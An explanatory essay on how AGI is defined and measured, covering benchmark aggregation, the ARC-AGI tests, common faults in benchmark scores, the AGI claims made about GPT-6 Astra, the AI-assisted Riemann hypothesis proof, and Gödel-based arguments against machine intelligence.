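The s's are the domain scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean and at p = −1 the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean. Fourati doesn't want to commit to one value, so he averages M(p) over the whole range from −1 to 1, which is the same as measuring the area under the curve. His results for the two models are:

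| Kind of average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Halfway (p = 0.5) | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Averaged over the range | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, so its true geometric mean is 0%. Fourati's calculation gives 16% only because it replaces every zero with a millionth of full marks, which stops the formula from breaking down at negative values of p. A replacement a thousand times smaller would have given about 8%. The overall figure of 24% hardly depends on the replacement.

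The geometric mean is also very sensitive to how the mind is divided into domains. McGrew's 2009 list treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one broad ability, though later versions of the theory separate them. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept them together, GPT-5 would have scored 4 out of 20 for long-term memory, instead of 0 out of 10 for storage and 4 out of 10 for retrieval. With the nine resulting domains weighted equally, its arithmetic mean would rise only from 58% to 62%, while its geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 55%. Dividing more finely can lower the scores. When Fourati takes geometric means within the domains as well, GPT-5's score falls from 60% to almost zero for hearing and from 70% to 19% for reasoning.

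A well-educated adult who was born deaf might score zero for hearing. That person's general intelligence would then be 0% by the geometric mean and around 90% by the arithmetic mean, which is much closer to the truth. Multiplying the scores makes sense for a job that needs every ability, but many jobs need only some of them.

Fourati offers some support for his measure from other tests. His 24% for GPT-5 is closer than the 58% figure to what versions of the model scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (about 18% and 10%), and his 7% for GPT-4 is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning test. Two matches are weak evidence, especially since ARC-AGI-2 scores rose enormously over the next few months. He also applies his method to 17 ordinary benchmarks, where Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets 67%, a little below its arithmetic mean of 72%. The small gap suggests balanced abilities, but none of the 17 benchmarks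 tests whether the model remembers anything from one day to the next. Fourati himself says that an aggregate score describes only what its tests cover.

The critique doesn't change which systems qualify as AGI, because Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks in every domain, and a system with full marks scores 100% on any of these averages. It affects only how to describe systems that fall short, and a list of their ten domain scores describes them better than any average.

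### From levels to profiles

Google DeepMind's researchers were meanwhile moving from a single label to a profile. In 2023 Morris and colleagues proposed the *Levels of AGI*, the scale on which AlphaGo counts as a virtuoso. In the lowest level above no AI, "emerging", systems are about equal to an unskilled person or slightly better. The higher levels compare systems with adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system beats everyone. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd defends the comparison with skilled people by arguing that employers hire specialists for most jobs, rather than people at random. A translation program, for example, should be compared with people who can translate.

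Each level has a narrow version and a general one, so a chess engine can be superhuman on the narrow version while a chatbot is only emerging on the general one. The general version must cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as planning and judging one's own work. According to Todd, the paper classified the AI of its time as emerging AGI but not competent AGI, and its 2025 update gave the same classification.

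Morris and colleagues did not supply a list of tasks, so whoever assigns a level must rely on their own judgement. A single level also describes uneven systems poorly. For example, a model that outperforms most mathematicians but can't remember anything from the day before has no obvious place on the scale.

Burnell and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the *Levels*, dealt with both problems in March 2026. They list ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (such as planning and resisting a wrong first impulse). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each use several of these blocks at once. Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it accomplishes, whatever mechanism it uses.

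Their procedure has three stages. Examiners first test the system on many tasks for each faculty, some easy for people and some very hard. They vary the format because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions for reasons unrelated to the faculty. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults under the same conditions, including the same instructions and access to tools. Finally, they calculate the share of these adults that the system beats on each faculty.

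Suppose 1,000 people take the tests, and a system beats 970 of them at reasoning, 640 at perception and 30 at learning. Its profile would include the 97th, 64th and 3rd percentiles, with no average. The low learning score makes it clear that the system will struggle with any job that people have to learn by doing. The profile also includes measurements of people on the same tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues have no such measurements and instead grade a system against their own idea of what a well-educated adult can do.

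Percentiles can also mislead, because they show how a system ranks against people but not how far apart their scores are. If 90% of people get full marks on an easy memory task, a system that misses one question drops below the 10th percentile, although it did almost as well as most people. Burnell and colleagues also ask examiners to report how uncertain each estimate is, since the same AI can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

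The framework's main weakness is that it came without results for any real system. The paper profiles only three hypothetical ones. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Many good tests were already public, and the researchers were working with academics on private replacements.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests concentrate on one ability, learning something unfamiliar from very little experience. In the first version, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid. This takes no knowledge beyond what small children grasp, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every puzzle has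 its own rule, so memorising the answers to old puzzles should not help much.

The claim that humans can solve these tests has had several meanings. In 2024, LeGris and colleagues at New York University gave the first version of ARC-AGI to more than 1,700 people online, who solved 64% of the public evaluation puzzles on average. For ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the organisers tested puzzles on about 400 members of the public and kept those that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The group as a whole therefore scores 100%, while the average participant solved about 60%. A claim that humans score 100% on a test like this may only mean that somebody could solve each puzzle, and a machine that scores 70% could be ahead of the typical person.

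For five years, models made little progress on the first version of ARC-AGI. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far stronger model, scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 76%, and 88% when OpenAI let it use 172 times as much computation. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose much faster. Those that Fourati collected in November 2025 range from 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In April 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks test results, listed OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 at 85.0%.

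ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced still pictures with small games. It has 135 environments, by the blogger ddxgz's count, and none comes with instructions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the player has to explore, infer the goal, learn how the game works and then plan. A person might press each key once, notice that one moves a block, and guess that the block belongs on the matching square.

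ARC-AGI-3's organisers count a system's actions as well as its wins, and compare that count with the number of actions people needed on the same level. Otherwise, a program could get through many games by trying everything. If people finish a level in 40 actions and a program takes 4,000, the program has learned far less from each action. A low score can therefore mean that a system failed to finish, or that it took many more actions than people did.

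Chollet said at the launch that even the best models scored below 1% and that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the third test and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, compared with GPT-5.5's 85% on the second test.

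One explanation is that the developers had prepared their models for grid puzzles. Each puzzle has a new rule but the same format, so a company can generate thousands of similar ones for practice. Another is that exploring without instructions is a different ability from spotting a pattern in examples. Both are probably partly true, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed. A near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-2 was a poor guide to how a model would handle the next unfamiliar task. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the foundation's warning that the third test's closed, predictable puzzle worlds don't capture the open-endedness of the real world.

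### How scores go wrong

All these measurements share a few faults, most of which leave signs that a reader can look for.

A model may have seen the test, because developers train models on much of the internet, which includes many published exams with their answers. Hendrycks and colleagues add that companies sometimes deliberately train on material very close to a test. The usual sign is that the score drops when examiners reword the questions or change the numbers. For example, if a model solves a famous puzzle about a farmer and three animals, then gives the same answer after someone has changed the animals so that the answer is different, it has remembered the solution rather than worked it out. Burnell and colleagues recommend private questions and independent examiners for this reason. ARC-AGI-3 has a public set, a fully private set and a "semi-private" set. The organisers don't publish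 the semi-private puzzles, but they must send them to the companies' models during testing.

Some tests have errors in their answer keys, and even a sensible way of choosing questions can let them in. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions launched in January 2025, is an example. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the organisers gave every submitted question to the leading models and threw out those that the models answered correctly. Of more than 70,000 submissions, about 13,000 stumped the models and went on to human reviewers. This filter removes easy questions, but a question with a wrong official answer can also pass it, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions,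 though a review by the organisers found a lower rate. On a test with such errors, strong models from different companies tend to stall at about the same score below 100%, and often agree on the answers that are marked wrong.

The same filter makes early progress look faster than it is. The best model at the exam's launch scored 8.3%, and Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 48.4% by February 2026. But the organisers chose questions that models of the time failed, so the first scores were bound to be low, and newer models were likely to gain some points even without becoming much better at science.

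Once most leading models score above 90% on a test, it reveals little about the differences between them, and the remaining gaps may come from luck or faulty questions. People may also wrongly conclude that models have the ability the test was named after. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 quickly became less useful as tests because models had improved a great deal, but GPT-5.5's first attempts at ARC-AGI-3 showed that models still lacked people's general ability to learn unfamiliar tasks.

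The harness, the software that decides what a model sees and remembers during a test, can affect the score as much as the model does. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard harness and, according to AGI Society, 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Both scores are accurate, so a headline that gives only one is incomplete. Two models' scores are comparable only if both used the same harness, and comparing a model with people also requires checking what notes and tools the people had.

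The last fault, which is harder to detect, is that a test designed for people may measure something else in a machine. GPT-4 got no credit for a task that includes saying which letter is missing from "do_r". That failure would suggest a reading problem in an adult, but GPT-4 reads and writes well. It processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes single letters hard to identify. Reaction-time tests have a similar problem, because a model's delay in saying "hello" depends partly on how busy the company's computers are.

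*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that a single common factor, resembling a very strong version of g in humans, accounted for 92% of the variation among models on a set of four benchmarks in 2023 and 2024. The share fell to 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length. Within about two years, a new training method had changed how machine abilities correlate. Psychologists needed a century of data on human minds to build the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and nobody has a comparable theory of machine abilities that would stay accurate long enough to be useful.

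The paper also reports that language models' rankings on human psychological tests did not predict their rankings by behaviour on matching tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Those tests concern attitudes rather than abilities, so the result doesn't directly undermine the ten-domain score. But it is a good reason to check whether a model that scores well on "planning" or "memory" also plans and remembers well in the work it is meant to do.

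## Judging a claim that AGI has arrived

Prominent people announced the arrival of AGI in 2023, early in 2026 and again in September 2026. They were talking about different systems and mostly relied on different definitions, when they gave one at all. Five questions will sort out most announcements of this kind:

1. Which definition does the claimant use? If they give none, try the one their organisation has published.
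2. Which exact system do they mean? The answer should cover the version of the model, its harness and tools, and how much computation it used.
3. What did the tests cover, and who ran them?
4. Which parts of the definition did nobody test?
5. Would the result have counted as AGI before anyone knew it? Look for a written statement that predates the test.

Tests can overstate or understate a test-taker's ability. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's nonverbal cues. A test-taker may also do badly only because the procedure is unfamiliar.

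### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told a press briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He expected that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and he thought "it might be about this model". He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interprets as a claim about history rather than a measurement.

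Brockman also hedged, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a concept about the company's mission, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). His plainest statement, which the AGI Society quotes, was "For me personally, I do think we're there."

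Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell units, and that another 400,000 processors were on the way. These statements are good advertising for Nvidia, and the number of chips used to train a model isn't evidence of what it can do. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Gary Marcus's reply, made within hours, that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

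Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman could have used the definition in OpenAI's Charter, but he didn't claim that Astra meets its standard of outperforming people at most paid work. His most specific argument, as Information Age reports it, was that Astra can use a computer to fill in forms and work through spreadsheets, often faster than any person. Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

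### Which system, and what the tests covered

Days after the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases can break down. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and that OpenAI then used Astra to put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is therefore much weaker evidence for a claim about Astra than for a claim that OpenAI has built something remarkable.

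The best-known result that does belong to Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, the games without instructions, and an outside organisation ran the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at several levels of reasoning effort with two harnesses, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
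| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, carries forward only the notes Astra writes. The other harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so Astra can build on earlier work. Extra reasoning effort made a large difference with the standard harness and almost none with the other. Much of Astra's trouble on the standard harness therefore probably came from losing its earlier reasoning rather than from an inability to work out the games.

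The right score depends on the comparison. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies. There is a case for using the 99.9% score to compare Astra with people, because human players also keep their reasoning between moves. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra fell well short of that.

Astra's efficiency was the bigger surprise, because ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games. With OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among players who had finished it, drawn from about 500 members of the public.

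ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, for two reasons. It had already said at the benchmark's launch in March that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of small games tests very few of those skills.

Most of the other launch scores came from OpenAI itself. They range from 100% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking, to 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers business tasks across several applications. Between these are 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath problems and 72.6% on a test of computer use. AutomationBench, where the score was lowest, is the closest of these tests to the Charter's definition of AGI.

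Independent results were mixed. Live Science reported that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, gave Astra the same overall score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the version of its index then in use. Astra fell in the firm's ranking for workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and did worse than Sol on customer support and reasoning about long documents.

OpenAI also changed the figures it reported. A draft sent to journalists gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the public page gave 99.9%. Both scores appear in ARC Prize's results, at different effort settings, so OpenAI seems to have replaced one genuine score with a better one. A company can make a model look stronger without inventing results, by reporting the best of several runs. Live Science reports that after the launch OpenAI also changed Astra's published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0%, then changed it back.

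### The AGI Society's comparison and the ten-task test

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed. It first conceded that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

The table's first two entries are the Imitation Game, better known as the Turing test, and the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by originating something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. For both, the entry under Astra is "Prior GPT evidence", so the support comes from older models and not from tests of Astra. That may not matter for conversation, where Astra is unlikely to be worse than its predecessors. ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest case of direct, independent evidence.

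The society's list also includes tests that require more than text. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a robot has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Other entries concern driving and general-purpose robots. None of the Astra scores the society cites come from physical tasks. This gap matters under the definition in OpenAI's Charter, because much paid work is physical, but someone who defines AGI by cognition can reasonably ignore it. The society says that Astra has not been directly evaluated on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

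Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote a more demanding test at the end of 2024 for a bet on what AI could do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success on at least eight of its ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Some tasks seem achievable, such as following the plot of a new film, picking up an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Others require Pulitzer-quality books or Nobel-quality discoveries with little or no human help.

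*On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum thread, quotes Marcus as writing when Astra came out that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten. Three days later he estimated that Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI. Marcus is a critic with a stake in the bet, so his estimates may be low, but even double his higher estimate would be four, and the test requires eight.

Forrester objects that several of the bet's ten tasks describe superintelligence. That seems right, since almost nobody could win a Pulitzer and a Nobel, and a machine could match most people at most things while failing three or four of the tasks. Forrester also complains that Marcus helped write the ten-domain definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, then used the bet instead when he replied to Huang. Marcus had published both before Astra existed, though. The switch would matter more if Astra had passed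 the ten-domain test, but nobody has published its score.

### The case that AGI is already here

The oldest argument that AGI has arrived is still one of the best. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced that AGI was here and compared the language models of the time with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task. Musser explains this to mean that a system gains a much broader ability by mastering language. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still be able to do mathematics or play chess. A language model has no clean division between language and reasoning, so people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things. It can also use other programs for tasks it does poorly.

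On this view, flaws don't count against generality, just as a person can be bad at chess or singing and still have general intelligence. The argument is consistent, and its standard was fixed long before Astra. But it doesn't help Huang or Brockman much, because if breadth is enough, AGI had arrived by 2023 and September 2026 only brought a better model.

In early 2026, academics argued in a Nature comment that human-level intelligence had already arrived, and an investment firm declared AGI at about the same time. *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, a sceptical blog post, endorses the philosopher Edward Feser's reply that the academics defined intelligence too loosely. Here too, the disagreement was more about what to call the models' abilities than about what the models could do.

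Mathematical work in autumn 2026 gave the case that AGI has arrived much stronger evidence of skill. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane.

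*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an independent guide to the proof, divides the argument into three steps. The first and hardest step limits how far certain sums over the primes can rise above their expected values, on stretches of numbers as far out as one likes. A zero to the right of the line would make the sums exceed that limit, so there can't be one. The function's symmetry then rules out unwanted zeros on the left.

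Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks. He chose the approach and steered the search towards a simpler problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps in areas where he was not an expert. Kit Yates, who writes about mathematics, expects people to remember this as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest mental pursuit (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

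The result also does fairly well on the fifth question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, says that for three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. The blogger thezvi quotes him at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. But a warning sign of dangerous ability is different from a test of generality. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in the ten-domain score, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its total.

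Other results from the same weeks are less well established. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a computer-checked proof of a 1979 conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic calculations. Anthropic acknowledged in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements matched the mathematical claims, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). A physicist on OpenAI's reasoning team also worked with Astra on a proposed quantum theory of gravity, which other researchers have not yet verified and some dispute. OpenAI's September proof on Navier–Stokes is less trusted than the Riemann proof, partly because of complaints that the company relied on earlier researchers more than it had acknowledged, as Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* reports.

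### Where the Riemann proof stands

Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, instead of a conventional paper. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before it. A false proof could still pass if the kernel had a bug, if the code interfered with the check, or if the final theorem were not the Riemann hypothesis.

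The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, dealt with all three possibilities within a day. They ran several independent checkers, some written in other languages, on a copy of the proof that could not execute hidden code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that other tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's version of the hypothesis.

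On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland at MIT both checked it independently and found no errors, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page explanation with help from several AI models, though it remains incomplete. (Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages for a written proof, which many outlets repeated, was a joke for which he later apologised.)

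So the proof is almost certainly correct, but people don't yet fully understand it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, was "super excited" that somebody had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that AI had done so much of the work. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that, as of 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided what to do about its $1 million prize for a solution. The institute's rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so it could hardly pay anyone before the end of 2028. That delay is procedural and doesn't indicate a flaw in the proof.

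### The case against

The most serious gap is lasting learning. Astra invented a compact shorthand for tracking the state of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but Huxiu notes that it discarded the notation after each use and could not build on it across tasks. None of the launch scores that the AGI Society cites measures whether Astra retains a skill from one day to the next. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, so anyone who claims AGI in the sense of a human-like learner needs to supply evidence of such retention.

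Reliability is also uneven. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. It wasn't Astra, and plenty of human shopkeepers lose money too. Still, success on a test with clear goals is a poor guide to how an AI will handle months of ordinary decisions, where nobody scores each step and mistakes accumulate.

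Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if people could not find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He was making a prediction and didn't name a task. The prediction is directly relevant to Legg's minimal AGI but hardly relevant to definitions based on paid work. If sceptics want it to be taken seriously, they should write down the tasks before testing the model on them.

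Another objection is that these systems still depend on human direction. Musser reports that Ben Goertzel tried Astra and found that it lacked a creative spark and did only what he could do himself, though faster. He said this in September, and the Riemann proof makes the remark look less secure, at least for Anthropic's internal model. But Alpöge chose the problem and the line of attack, and VentureBeat observes that people still set the agenda in this kind of research. Human direction matters if a definition of AGI requires autonomy, but it's a weak objection to intelligence as such, because a doctoral student can be brilliant even if a supervisor picks the topic.

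Joscha Bach objects to the amount of data these models need. But the system he would like to see instead is more compact than a person, has read far less and learns much better, which is a higher standard than human ability. A fairer test would compare how much experience Astra and a person each need. The evidence on this is mixed, because Astra learns new games in fewer moves than most people, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read.

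People who define AGI differently can keep disagreeing about any machine, however capable. Their disagreement therefore doesn't prove that AGI hasn't arrived, although Huxiu argues that it does because a real arrival would end the debate.

### Verdicts under each definition

The verdicts below are for GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI launched it in September. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, as thezvi notes, and a claim about that model would need its own answers to the five questions. "Not shown" means that published evidence is missing, not that the model failed a test.

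| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes | It can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, but so could the models of 2023 |
| A typical person (Legg's minimal AGI) | Not shown | Nobody has shown that it keeps what it learns, as people typically do |
| A well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not shown, probably no | It has no published score, and one zero for memory storage would rule it out |
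| A sample of adults (Burnell and colleagues) | Not shown | Nobody has published its results on all ten faculties beside people's |
| Most paid work (OpenAI's Charter) | No | It scored 41.4% on business tasks, and the definition doesn't exclude physical work |
| Share of jobs (Nilsson) | In part | It can do some office work, but nobody has counted the whole jobs it could hold |
| Efficient learning (Chollet, ARC Prize) | Not shown | It beat typical players' efficiency in small games, which cover few human skills |
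| All environments (Legg and Hutter) | No verdict | The scale has no pass mark |
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence (Aguirre) | Arguably | It can carry out long tasks by itself, and the answer turns on how much intelligence he would require |
| Eight of ten hard tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | No | Marcus estimates one or two |

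## Judging whether AGI can be built

GPT-6 Astra meets the loosest definitions of AGI, but nobody has shown that it meets the stricter ones. Some skeptics think AGI is impossible in principle, so that no computer could match the human mind, however large or well programmed. Others think it is impossible in practice, because building it would take more time, data or energy than anyone will ever have. Many critics inside AI research claim only that current methods won't produce it.

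These claims need different evidence. Showing that AGI is impossible in principle requires a proof, or the discovery that brains do something no computer can do. Showing that it is impossible in practice requires an estimate of the resources needed to build it. Critics of current methods have to identify weaknesses that persist as models get larger, and others can check their predictions within a few years.

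Showing that AGI is possible in principle does not show that people can build it. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make this point by quoting the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. Similarly, a critic who is right that language models won't lead to AGI has given no reason to think that a different design would fail.

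Critics of language models don't always make clear which claim they are making. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorted the best-known objections and found that many come down to what a model can learn from a feasible amount of data, even when they sound like stronger claims. For example, a critic might say that a language model can't contain a picture of the physical world. A large enough neural network could in principle represent almost any such picture, so the dispute is over whether training on text would produce it.

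### The argument from the brain

The main reason to think AGI is possible is that human brains already do what it would have to do, and brains are physical objects. The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into a short argument in 2010, which *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI* sets out roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
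3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Emulating a brain means running a computer model detailed enough to reproduce what the brain does. By "AI" Chalmers means human-level AI, by "before long" he means within centuries, and the defeaters include disasters such as a nuclear war. Because the argument allows for such long delays and for disasters, its conclusion is a weak forecast. The argument is more useful for locating disagreements, because anyone who thinks AGI is impossible has to reject one of its steps.

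The philosopher J. R. Lucas rejected the first because he held that the mind is not a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain obeys physical laws but thinks some involve processes no computer can calculate, so a digital emulation would leave something out. John Searle accepted that computers could simulate a brain but denied that the simulation would have a mind. Hubert Dreyfus also conceded that brain simulation is possible in theory, and aimed his criticism at programs made of explicit rules. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that thinking is a form of computation but deny that engineers can feasibly reproduce it. LeCun, Marcus and Chollet can accept the whole argument because they object only to how companies are currently trying to build AGI.

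Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject the second step in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that the brain is a complex system of a kind that mathematics can't model well enough to run on a computer. The weather is also a complex system, and simulations can produce realistic weather even though nobody can forecast the exact weather two months ahead. Similarly, an artificial mind would need to think as well as a person, but it wouldn't need to predict any particular person's next thought. Ernie Lepore, a philosopher who endorsed the book, went further and wrote that every dialogue is different, so old patterns never work and "AI must fail". Progress in conversational AI has since counted against that prediction.

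Brain emulation remains far off. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion. The companies working towards AGI aren't trying to copy brains, but the argument requires only that at least one route to AGI exists.

### Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that no such route exists comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent system F that can handle basic arithmetic, there is a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F is consistent, it can't prove G. That is what G states, so G is true.

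Lucas argued in 1961 that a machine must be "a concrete instantiation of a formal system", as quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025). So if somebody claims that Lucas's mind is equivalent to a certain machine, there is a sentence G that the machine can't prove but Lucas can see is true. Lucas concluded that his mind must be more than that machine, and that the same reasoning applies to any other. Penrose later assumed, for the sake of contradiction, that some formal system F contains every method of proof available to people. Mathematicians trust their own methods, so they should trust F and accept its sentence G. But F can't prove G, so it can't contain all their methods.

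The argument's weak point is its assumption that F is consistent. Lucas can prove only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To know that G is true, he has to know that F is consistent. For a system complicated enough to describe a human mind, it's hard to see how anyone could know this. Even expert logicians get it wrong in much simpler cases. Gottlob Frege spent years constructing a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out that it contained a contradiction.

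The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists objections to Lucas's argument, starting with consistency. Another objection, from the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, is that the argument may show only that if I am a machine, I can't find out which one. Wrigley's *Gödel and the nature of the mind* concludes that Gödel's theorems don't imply that the mind is anything other than a computer.

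The theorem also doesn't limit AI in the way Lucas supposed. A language model's program follows exact rules, but the statements it produces can contradict each other, so they don't form a consistent formal system. Alan Turing observed in a 1947 lecture that such theorems might rule out a machine that is both infallible and intelligent, but not an intelligent machine that makes mistakes. Even if Lucas were right, no definition of AGI in common use requires a system to prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose would have a stronger case if someone found a process in the brain that no computer could simulate, even approximately, but nobody has found one.

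### Understanding, bodies and practical skill

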